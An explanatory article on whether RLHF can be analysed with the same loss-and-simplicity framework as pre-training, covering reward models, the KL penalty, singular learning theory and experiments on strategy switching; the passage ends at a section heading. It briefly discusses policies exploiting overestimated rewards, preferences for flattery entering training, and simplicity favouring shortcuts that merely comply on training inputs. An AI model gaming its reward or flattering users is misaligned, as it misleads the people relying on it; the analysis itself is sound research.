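# Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback can be described by the same loss-and-simplicity framework as pre-training

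## What is being asked about RLHF and pre-training?

Developers train large language models in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. Later stages turn this text predictor into an assistant. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that people are likely to prefer, as estimated by a second model.

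According to one account of pre-training, a network ends up with solutions that are simple and predict the text well. It is an open question whether this account also applies to RLHF, partly because researchers have not settled what that would mean.

### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pre-training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

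$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8, that token adds $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ to the sum. At a probability of 0.01, it would add 4.6.

A model with a low loss continues text in ways typical of its corpus, which is often not what a user wants. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pre-trained, completed it with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and other fragments typical of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other later training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

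### The stages of RLHF

The standard RLHF method comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes how the pre-trained model GPT-3 was turned into an assistant called InstructGPT. Later pipelines are more elaborate but have the same parts.

The process begins with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the model trained on about 13,000 prompts with the same next-token loss as pre-training. The loss on held-out examples started to worsen after one pass through the data, but the team trained for sixteen passes because longer training raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings. So although this stage shares its loss with pre-training, low loss on unseen text was no longer the goal.

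Next come the comparisons. Labelers saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them, and each ranking yields a set of pairs with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. A reward model then learns to predict the winners. It is a language model whose last layer gives way to one that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, converts a difference in scores into a probability:

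$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each should win half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response should win about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, which is again a cross-entropy loss, but over two possible outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can only determine differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

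The labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When the team split the labelers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of a held-out group with 69.6%.

The last stage is reinforcement learning proper. The model under training is now a policy $\pi$, a probability distribution over whole responses to each prompt. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The objective to maximise is

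$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses that the policy itself produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the policy assigns high probability to responses that are improbable under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy may move towards responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of the same textbook, calls this penalty the most popular way of restraining RLHF as of 2026.

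Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT models worse at some public language benchmarks, so the team added a term to the objective that raised the probability of pre-training text. The objective for the final models therefore still included next-token prediction.

### Why the account may not carry over

On the loss-and-simplicity account, training a network favours parameter settings that combine low loss with low complexity. It can therefore favour a simple solution over a more accurate but more complicated one when data are scarce, then shift to the accurate one as data accumulate.

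In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make this argument with AI alignment in mind. They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics whose free energy formula expresses the trade-off between loss and simplicity. The theorems concern an idealised Bayesian learner, and applying them to networks trained by gradient descent relies on experiments, mostly with small models. The account is therefore a partly tested hypothesis even for pre-training.

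Three features of RLHF make it doubtful that the pre-training framework extends to it. One is that its target is a reward. Pre-training uses cross-entropy, which measures fit to existing text and which a Bayesian can read directly as the probability of the data. A reward is not the probability of anything, so *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, first has to use a principle from control theory to turn rewards into probabilities. In RLHF, the reward also comes from a model of people's judgements, which have their own biases. Lambert's *Preference Data* lists several that pass into training data, including preferences for long answers and flattery. A policy can therefore fit the reward model closely and still be a poor fit to what people want.

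Reinforcement learning also differs from pre-training in the source of its data. A pre-training corpus is fixed, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates the responses it learns from, so every update changes the next batch. According to Liu and colleagues, an RLHF reward model that is accurate on the responses people compared may therefore be inaccurate on those the optimised policy produces, and optimisation tends to concentrate on responses whose reward is greatly overestimated. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues identify this loop between model and data as a further challenge for their own programme.

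RLHF also has a different starting point. In the Bayesian version of the account, all the candidate solutions compete from a broad prior, which can be pictured as the random weights of a new network. RLHF starts from a network already trained on a large part of the written record. Politeness in French would take an enormous amount of machinery to build from random weights, but perhaps only a very small adjustment to bring out of a pre-trained model, so it is unclear whether to call it a simple behaviour or a complex one. Lambert reports a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that reinforcement learning tends to settle on high-reward policies close, in KL divergence, to the model it began with. This preference for nearby policies could look very much like a preference for simple ones, even though the two are different.

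### What hangs on the answer

Human feedback never determines a model's behaviour on every input. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and more than 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues found that the finished model could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning data held very few examples of either. Something other than the comparisons determined this behaviour, and although the result was welcome here, it need not be. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that following human values faithfully may take a great many rules and exceptions, while a shortcut that complies on most training inputs takes far fewer, so a preference for simplicity would select the shortcut. If the loss-and-simplicity account extends to RLHF, developers can ask in advance which shortcuts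 are simplest and collect comparisons that rule them out. If it does not, they cannot rely on that reasoning and have to look for the deciding factor in the pre-trained model or in the details of the optimiser.

### Four senses of "the same framework"

The claim that RLHF does or does not fit the same framework as pre-training can mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

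The claim may be that each stage of RLHF minimises an objective of the form the framework requires, a term for fit plus a penalty. The fit term needs little proof for supervised fine-tuning and the reward model, because both use cross-entropy. For the reinforcement learning stage, Liu and colleagues treat the KL penalty as a familiar kind of statistical regulariser, and other work goes further and interprets the whole objective as Bayesian inference. Algebra can settle whether the objective has this form but little else, because the KL penalty measures how far a policy's outputs have moved from the reference model's, and two policies at the same distance may differ greatly in internal complexity.

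A stronger claim is that both stages of training favour the same kind of simplicity. Work on pre-training measures simplicity by the learning coefficient, which is low when many nearby parameter settings perform about equally well, or by description length, the number of bits needed to specify a solution. Reinforcement learning might instead favour whatever the pre-trained model already represents in an accessible way. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) addressed an early form of this question, asking whether the principles behind such biases in supervised fine-tuning also hold in reinforcement learning fine-tuning. According to its title, the bias is in the same direction.

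The claim may also be about how models change during training. Small language models first learn which words tend to follow which, then longer phrases, and later more general methods such as continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. Elliott and colleagues found a similar progression in reinforcement learning, from simple policies with low reward to complex ones with higher reward. Their agent started from random weights and learned, without human feedback, to find a piece of cheese on a small grid. RLHF starts with a model that is already complex, and could either add to that complexity or reduce it by narrowing the range of responses.

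Finally, someone may mean that the account predicts behaviour on new inputs as well for RLHF as it does for pre-training. This sense matters most for safety and is the hardest to establish. Even if the objective, the kind of simplicity and the course of training all matched, prediction could still fail because nobody can measure the simplicity of competing behaviours in a large model precisely enough to rank them. A rule of thumb such as "expect the simplest behaviour that scores well" might also work in RLHF without a full match, for reasons unrelated to Bayesian statistics.

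### Human feedback and verifiable rewards

Much of the recent evidence comes from a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses a program to check answers instead of human preferences. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, illustrates how this differs from RLHF with two prompts. The first asks the model to explain opportunity cost, which can have many good answers, so scoring them requires judging clarity, completeness and helpfulness. The second asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and the model earns 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise.

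RLHF and RLVR both push a policy towards higher expected reward, and they can use the same algorithms. But RLVR usually has no reward model, so it has no learned approximation of human judgement that could be too simple. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the KL penalty, the term that most resembles a regulariser, as optional in practice. Liu and colleagues attribute the statistical difficulty of RLHF to noise and disagreement in the feedback, and that of RLVR to the rarity of correct answers, which the policy has to find by chance before it can learn from them. According to Lambert, RLVR may also revisit the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas instruction fine-tuning makes one or two passes over its data. An RLVR result can therefore inform the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, if applied with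 care, but it has no bearing on how a reward model generalises.

Gains from reinforcement learning can transfer unevenly between tasks. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pre-trained model with four billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts per run. They kept the optimiser fixed and varied only the prompts and the source of the reward. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the model scored 71.6% before this training. Training on mathematics with an automatic checker raised the score to 79.8%, and training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 79.2%, although the second run never used a reference answer. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a baseline, the run with the checker won 29.9% of the time and the run with the reward model won 61.2%.

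The prompts account for part of that gap. When Yin and colleagues kept the mathematics prompts and replaced the checker with the reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose by 4.4 points. On broader questions drawn from the web, the same change added 12.7. The kind of reward mattered more when answers could differ in more than their final line, which is also when human approval can distinguish between them most. Yin and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in every run, including those they class as RLHF, so the experiment doesn't show what the KL penalty does. Benchmark scores also don't show which of several equally good solutions a model has found, which is what the loss-and-simplicity account is about.

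## How do loss and simplicity explain what pre-training learns?

Many different settings of a network's parameters can predict a body of text about equally well. A model that completes "17 + 25 =" correctly may have memorized the answer or learned to add, and the difference shows only on sums that are not in the text. Low loss alone cannot explain which of the two training produces, so the loss-and-simplicity account also counts complexity. Researchers can put loss and complexity in the same units by counting the bits in a message or by measuring volumes of parameter space, and the two methods lead to almost the same formula.

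### Description length and next-token loss

Imagine sending a dataset $D$ to someone in as few bits as possible. One method is to send a model $p$ first, then the data in a code built from that model. An efficient code spends $-\log_2 q$ bits on an event to which the model gives probability $q$, so good predictions make for short messages. The whole message has a description length of

$$K(p) - \log_2 p(D)$$

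bits. Here $K(p)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the model, the length of the shortest computer program that computes its probabilities. The other term is the model's total loss on the data.

Suppose ten coin tosses give seven heads. A fair-coin model has no parameter to send and uses one bit per toss, or 10 bits in total. A model with a 70% chance of heads needs only 8.8 bits for the tosses, but the message must also state the 70%. That takes about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits for $n$ tosses, because $n$ tosses determine the chance of heads only to within roughly $1/\sqrt n$, and further digits would be wasted. For ten tosses this is 1.7 bits, so the biased-coin model needs 10.5 bits in total, more than the fair-coin model. For 10,000 tosses with 7,000 heads, the fair-coin model needs 10,000 bits and the biased-coin model about 8,820, of which only 7 are for the parameter.

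No program can compute $K(p)$ for every model. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, get round this with prequential coding, in which nobody sends the model at all. Sender and receiver begin with identical untrained models and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first item using the untrained model. Both then train on that item, the sender encodes the second item using the updated model, and so on to the end. The two copies never diverge, so the receiver can decode every item and finishes with the trained model for free. The cost is

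$$L_{\text{preq}}(D) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} -\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(d_{i+1})$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters after training on the first $i$ items. Each term is the loss on an item that the model has not yet trained on, so the total is the area under the learning curve. Strictly, one must add the length of the training program, which both parties need.

When pre-training makes a single pass through its corpus, the network predicts every batch before training on it, and the sum of those losses gives a code length for the corpus. Complexity appears in this sum as slow learning. If two models reach the same final loss, but one has a loss 0.5 bits per token higher than the other for a billion tokens along the way, its code is 500 million bits longer. However, gradient descent does not minimise this sum, because each step lowers the loss of the current parameters regardless of how quickly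 the network has learned.

Elmoznino and colleagues' main result is about in-context learning, the ability of a trained model to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its parameters. The earlier part of the prompt serves as the dataset, and the model's activations encode the rule inferred so far. Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum of next-token losses along the sequence, which is exactly the prequential code length of that sequence. Pre-training therefore directly favours networks that infer simple rules from their prompts. This does not imply that the network's own parameters implement something simple. In experiments with linear functions, sums of sine waves and the code-breaking game Mastermind, Elmoznino and colleagues found that this objective led to better generalisation than minimising error on examples already seen, although the resulting models could underfit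 or fail on new tasks.

### The free energy formula

The Bayesian version starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over parameter settings $w$ before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each setting by the probability that this setting gives to the data. For a region $W$ of parameter space, adding up the results gives

$$Z_n(W) = \int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

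where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on them. A region's posterior probability is proportional to $Z_n(W)$. Its free energy is $F_n(W) = -\log Z_n(W)$, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Sumio Watanabe, the mathematician who developed singular learning theory, showed that under certain technical conditions and for large $n$,

$$F_n(W) \approx n\,L_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n$$

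Here $w^*$ is the best setting in the region, $L_n(w^*)$ is its average loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), $\lambda(w^*)$ is its learning coefficient, and the logarithm is natural. The omitted terms, which include the prior's contribution, grow more slowly than those shown.

The learning coefficient describes how the basin around $w^*$ narrows towards the bottom. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that $V(\epsilon)$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and its loss near the minimum is $w^2$. A tolerance of 0.0001 lets $w$ range from −0.01 to 0.01, a width of 0.02. If the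 loss is $w^4$, the same tolerance gives a width of 0.2. In general the widths are $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so the learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient. The coefficient therefore works as a count of effective parameters, with half a unit for each one that the data determine in the ordinary quadratic way. The biased coin has one such parameter, which is why its term is $\tfrac12\log n$.

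The same reasoning explains the $\log n$. After $n$ examples, a setting whose average loss is $\epsilon$ above the minimum has lost a factor of $e^{n\epsilon}$ in probability relative to the best one, so only settings within about $1/n$ of the minimum keep much of their probability. Their volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus the logarithm of that is $\lambda\log n$. The coefficient $\lambda$ depends on how fast the basin around the minimum narrows as the allowed excess loss shrinks, so a loss of $100w^2$ has the same coefficient as $w^2$ although its basin is ten times narrower. The result is often summarised as a preference for wide basins, which is close but not exact.

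Free energy is also a code length, but only if the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, as next-token loss is. Over the whole parameter space, $Z_n$ is then the probability of the entire dataset, which equals the probability of the first example, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The free energy, $-\log Z_n$, is therefore the prequential code length of a Bayesian learner.

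### When the preference switches

A simple solution may have a loss 0.01 nats per example higher than an accurate one, but a learning coefficient that is lower by 20. Over $n$ examples, the accurate solution lowers the total loss by $0.01n$ nats and adds $20\log n$ to the complexity term. These amounts are equal when $n/\log n = 20/0.01 = 2{,}000$, at about 19,800 examples.

| Examples | Saved on the data (nats) | Cost in complexity (nats) | Lower free energy |
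|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | Simple, by 128 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | Simple, by 84 |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | About equal |
| 30,000 | 300 | 206 | Accurate, by 94 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 | Accurate, by 770 |

Near the switch, every 1,000 additional examples multiply the odds in favour of the accurate solution by about 8,000, so its posterior probability rises from 1% to 99% within roughly 1,000 examples. A learner that followed the posterior would seem to acquire a new ability all at once.

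Simplicity also matters less as data accumulate, because the loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the complexity term only in proportion to $\log n$. If the tokens of a ten-trillion-token corpus were independent examples, which they are not, a loss lower by 0.001 nats per token would outweigh a difference of about 330 million in the learning coefficient. At that scale, simplicity affects only the choice between solutions whose losses on the corpus are almost identical. That choice can still matter, because such solutions may behave differently on subjects that the corpus barely covers.

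Applying the rule to real training requires a further assumption. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that after $t$ training steps, gradient descent favours the regions that a Bayesian posterior would favour after $n$ examples, where $n$ grows with $t$.

### Transformers that change strategy

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, looked for such a switch in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, using models with 2.65 million parameters. Each training sequence held 16 input-output pairs related by a hidden linear rule from a fixed pool, and the model had to predict each output from the pairs before it. One good strategy is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the rule from the pairs alone and so works for any rule. Another is to memorise the pool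 and work out which of its rules fits the pairs. Memorising gives a lower loss than ridge regression on the training distribution but a higher loss on rules from outside the pool.

With up to 128 rules in the pool, fully trained models behaved like the memorising strategy, and with 362 or more they behaved like ridge regression. With between 16 and 128 rules, models first approached ridge regression during training, then switched to memorisation. The formula predicts this switch if memorisation is both more accurate and more complex, so the team measured complexity. They randomly varied the parameters near their trained values and recorded the average rise in loss to estimate the learning coefficient. For memorising models, the estimate grew with the size of the pool and overtook the value for ridge regression at around the pool sizes where the switch began to occur.

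Models with large pools kept using ridge regression until training ended, which does not fit the Bayesian account. Memorisation has the lower loss for any finite pool, so a Bayesian learner must eventually switch to it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the models may have had too little capacity, been trained too little, or lost the ability to change, or that gradient descent may really differ from Bayesian inference. They could not determine which explanation was correct.

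Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same trade-off into numerical predictions. They trained transformers on linear regression, on a classification task, and on guessing the mix of balls in an urn from successive draws. For each task they wrote down a memorising predictor $M$ and a generalising predictor $G$, and they modelled the network's output as a weighted average of the two. After $N$ training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

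$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) \;-\; \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

$L_G$ and $L_M$ are the average losses of the two predictors on the training tasks. $K_G$ and $K_M$ are their complexities, which the team estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data with several standard programs and taking the smallest result. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set how fast evidence accumulates, and $\beta$ sets how heavily complexity counts.

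The team fitted only these three constants in each setting, using checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula closely reproduced the networks' predictions, including under conditions left out of the fit. Mean $R^2$ was 0.97 for regression, mean rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and mean agreement was 0.92 for classification. The formula implies that the time before a network switches to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and the urn experiments mostly supported this. When the two predictors give nearly the same outputs, the switch can take so long that it practically never happens. That may explain why Carroll and colleagues' models did not switch, since in the urn task even networks trained on a great many tasks drifted slowly towards memorisation.

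Wider networks memorised more, and the fit accounted for this with a smaller $\beta$, which suggests that the complexity penalty is weaker in larger networks. If that holds generally, measurements of simplicity bias in small models will overstate the bias in large ones.

These are the most precise predictions anyone has drawn from the account, but they were made for a case where both candidate strategies were known in advance and the loss and compressed size of each could be computed. Nobody has a comparable list of candidates for a large language model. The modelling by Wurgaft and colleagues also covers only sequences from the training tasks.

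### Stages in language models

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the learning coefficient while a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters trained on ordinary text. They divided training into stages wherever the coefficient levelled off, and only then checked whether the model's abilities changed at the same points. The model moved on from word pairs to common sequences of three and four tokens after about 900 steps, and by step 6,500 it had also begun to use token positions. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000 it formed an induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The team found no significant change in the fifth and last stage.

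The learning coefficient also fell at times. It fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and in a second model, a regression transformer with about 50,000 parameters, it fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000 while many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero. In the worked example, by contrast, complexity can only increase. A fall in complexity at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation of these stages as an open problem. Their experiment shows that the learning coefficient responds to real changes inside a network, but they leave the question of whether complexity causes those changes to future work.

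For larger models, the evidence is mostly about the order in which abilities appear. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 small tasks through the pre-training of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Copying appeared first, simple text manipulation and fact extraction soon after, and multi-step arithmetic late. Tasks built by chaining simpler ones mostly appeared after those simpler tasks. The order was similar across models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81, when the threshold for learning a task was a fixed accuracy, but not when it was a fraction of each model's own best score.

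The account predicts that models learn simple tasks before complex ones, but finding this order is weak evidence for the account, because a model can hardly spell a translated word backwards before it can translate. Liu, Sun and colleagues themselves note that notions of simplicity are often underspecified and that the usual measures of a function's simplicity cannot rank tasks like theirs.

### Is gradient descent a Bayesian learner?

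Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes parameters a little at a time, using the gradient on a small random batch of data. It has no prior and computes no posterior. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested how much this matters. In the main experiment, the team trained a small network a million times, from different random weights, to classify 10,000 images of handwritten digits as odd or even. They stopped each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They then recorded the network's answers on 100 other images and counted how often each pattern of answers occurred, out of about $10^{30}$ possible.

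For comparison, Mingard and colleagues approximated the Bayesian posterior, which gives how often each pattern would appear if weights were drawn at random and only the networks that fit the training data were kept. The two samples had 913 patterns in common. These made up 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the posterior, and the two probabilities for a given pattern typically agreed to within a factor of ten. They found similar agreement for other optimisers, architectures and datasets. They concluded that the bias comes mainly from how parameters map to functions, which is fixed before training starts, and that the choice of optimiser has a smaller effect.

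This is good evidence for half of the account, that SGD favors simpler solutions among those that fit the training data equally well. Every network in the comparison had zero training error, so the experiment doesn't test whether SGD would favor a simpler solution that was less accurate. The networks were also small classifiers, and answers to 100 yes-or-no questions describe a network only coarsely.

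Theory supports the resemblance between SGD and sampling from a Bayesian posterior only under conditions that real training may not meet. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would behave like a standard posterior sampling method if its gradient noise had the same size in every direction and everywhere in parameter space. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) assumes small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and noise that varies slowly across parameter space. Without noise, gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that a Bayesian posterior with any nonzero noise cannot get stuck this way, so the two can end in different places.

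*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) proves that an SGD step exactly equals a Bayesian update to the mean of a Gaussian distribution over parameters if the loss is replaced by its linear approximation at the current point. But the Gaussian's width stays the same after every update, whereas an ordinary posterior narrows as data accumulate. The linear approximation also carries no information about distant basins, so this result gives no reason to think that SGD compares their free energies.

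### What "simple" means

"Bias towards simplicity" has several formal meanings. It can mean that a network with random weights is more likely to compute any particular simple function than any particular complex one. It can also mean that such a network will probably compute a simple function. The second claim is much stronger, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured how much these claims can differ in networks that turn seven binary inputs into one binary output. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, and the number with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$. When the networks had modest random weights, the probability of each function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$. The two effects cancelled, so networks of every complexity were about equally common. When the weights were drawn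 from a distribution eight times as wide, most networks computed complex functions, even though the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function.

The difference persisted after training. The researchers trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker simplicity bias generalised significantly worse when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A mild preference for simplicity may therefore be too weak to produce simple solutions, and even a strong preference helps only if the target function is simple.

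The phrase can also refer to the solution training ends at, as in the experiment with odd and even digits, or to the order in which a network learns, as in the language models that learned word pairs first. A network could have either property without the other.

Measures of simplicity also disagree. Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the function and the choice of programming language. The learning coefficient depends on the architecture and the data, so Carroll and colleagues could measure it for trained networks but not for the ideal strategies those networks approximate. In the regression task, a program for the memorising strategy has to contain the whole pool of rules, so its length keeps growing with the pool. But Carroll and colleagues' estimates of the learning coefficient levelled off above 32 rules, perhaps because the networks had learned the pool only approximately. A researcher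 who chose the measure after seeing the result could make the account fit almost anything.

### How the optimiser changes the bias

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives reasons to think that the choice of optimiser affects what a network learns, which would mean that the bias doesn't come entirely from the architecture. Muon is a recent optimiser that trains networks faster than other optimisers do, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 model. The gradient for a matrix of weights is usually much larger in some directions than in others, and ordinary gradient descent moves the weights furthest in those directions. Muon rescales the update so that the step is about the same size in every direction.

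In a simplified linear network, gradient descent learns the components of a task one at a time, strongest first, so the complexity of the solution grows in steps. A simplified version of the Muon optimizer learns all the components at once and at the same speed. It is faster because it avoids the plateaus between steps, but this means it also skips the simpler solutions where gradient descent pauses.

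The choice of optimizer can change the final solution even when the training loss is the same. Dragutinović and colleagues built a small network with seven input formats and seven output formats for one underlying task, and trained it on 14 of the 49 possible pairings. Gradient descent found a single shared solution that worked for all 49. Simplified Muon learned the 14 pairings separately and failed on the rest, although both methods fit the training data perfectly. Similarly, a two-layer transformer generalized to related, unseen data when trained with SGD but not when trained with Muon.

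Gradient descent's bias was not always an advantage. The team also trained networks on handwritten digits with one added pixel whose position revealed the correct label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit for longer and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because SGD then relied on the pixel.

These experiments are small, and none shows how much Muon changes what a large language model learns. But they limit what we can conclude from the 2020 digit experiment, which predates Muon. The test images in that experiment came from the same source as the training images, and a network that had memorised the 14 pairings it was tested on would also have done well.

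## Can RLHF be written as minimising a loss?

RLHF can trivially be written as minimising a loss, because maximising a reward is the same as minimising its negative. With a KL penalty, RLHF also has a more useful similarity to pre-training. Its objective then measures distance from a target distribution, as cross-entropy does, and Bayes' rule could have produced that target. However, the target is a distribution over responses, while the loss-and-simplicity account is about parameters.

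### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, which the notation leaves out, the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so it can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator gives every response a positive weight, but the weights do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ gives a probability distribution:

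$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The denominator in the objective is therefore $Z\,\pi^*(y)$, and substituting this gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, and any other policy falls short of it by

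$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves this identity for RLHF, averaged over prompts, and *GIST* (2026) uses it for RLVR with a KL penalty. Maximising the RLHF objective is therefore the same as minimising a KL divergence from $\pi^*$. A real network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly. The optimum is then the policy with the smallest divergence among those the network can represent.

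Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.7, $0.2e \approx 0.54$ and $0.1e^2 \approx 0.74$. Dividing each by their sum, 1.98, gives optimal probabilities of about 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. At $\beta = 0.25$, the rewards count four times as much, and the optimal probabilities are about 0.002, 0.035 and 0.962. The table shows how four policies score.

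| Policy | Expected reward | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Optimum for β = 1 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Optimum for β = 0.25 | 1.96 | −0.15 | 1.43 |
| Always the third response | 2.00 | −0.30 | 1.42 |

A policy that always gives the best response does worse than the untrained reference model at $\beta = 1$, but comes within 0.01 of the optimum at $\beta = 0.25$.

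Pre-training also minimises a KL divergence, but in the opposite direction. Cross-entropy averages over text from the corpus, so the loss is high when a model gives a low probability to something that people wrote. The RLHF objective averages over responses that the policy writes, so it mainly penalises responses that $\pi^*$ makes improbable. For the policy that always gives the third response, the divergence in the pre-training direction is infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to two responses that $\pi^*$ sometimes produces. In the RLHF direction, the penalty for leaving them out is 0.99 at $\beta = 1$ and only 0.01 at $\beta = 0.25$.

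Training can also target $\pi^*$ by minimising the KL divergence in the direction used in pre-training. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning does this if it gives more weight to responses with higher rewards. With perfect optimisation, a policy flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$ would reach it in either direction.

### The reference model as a prior

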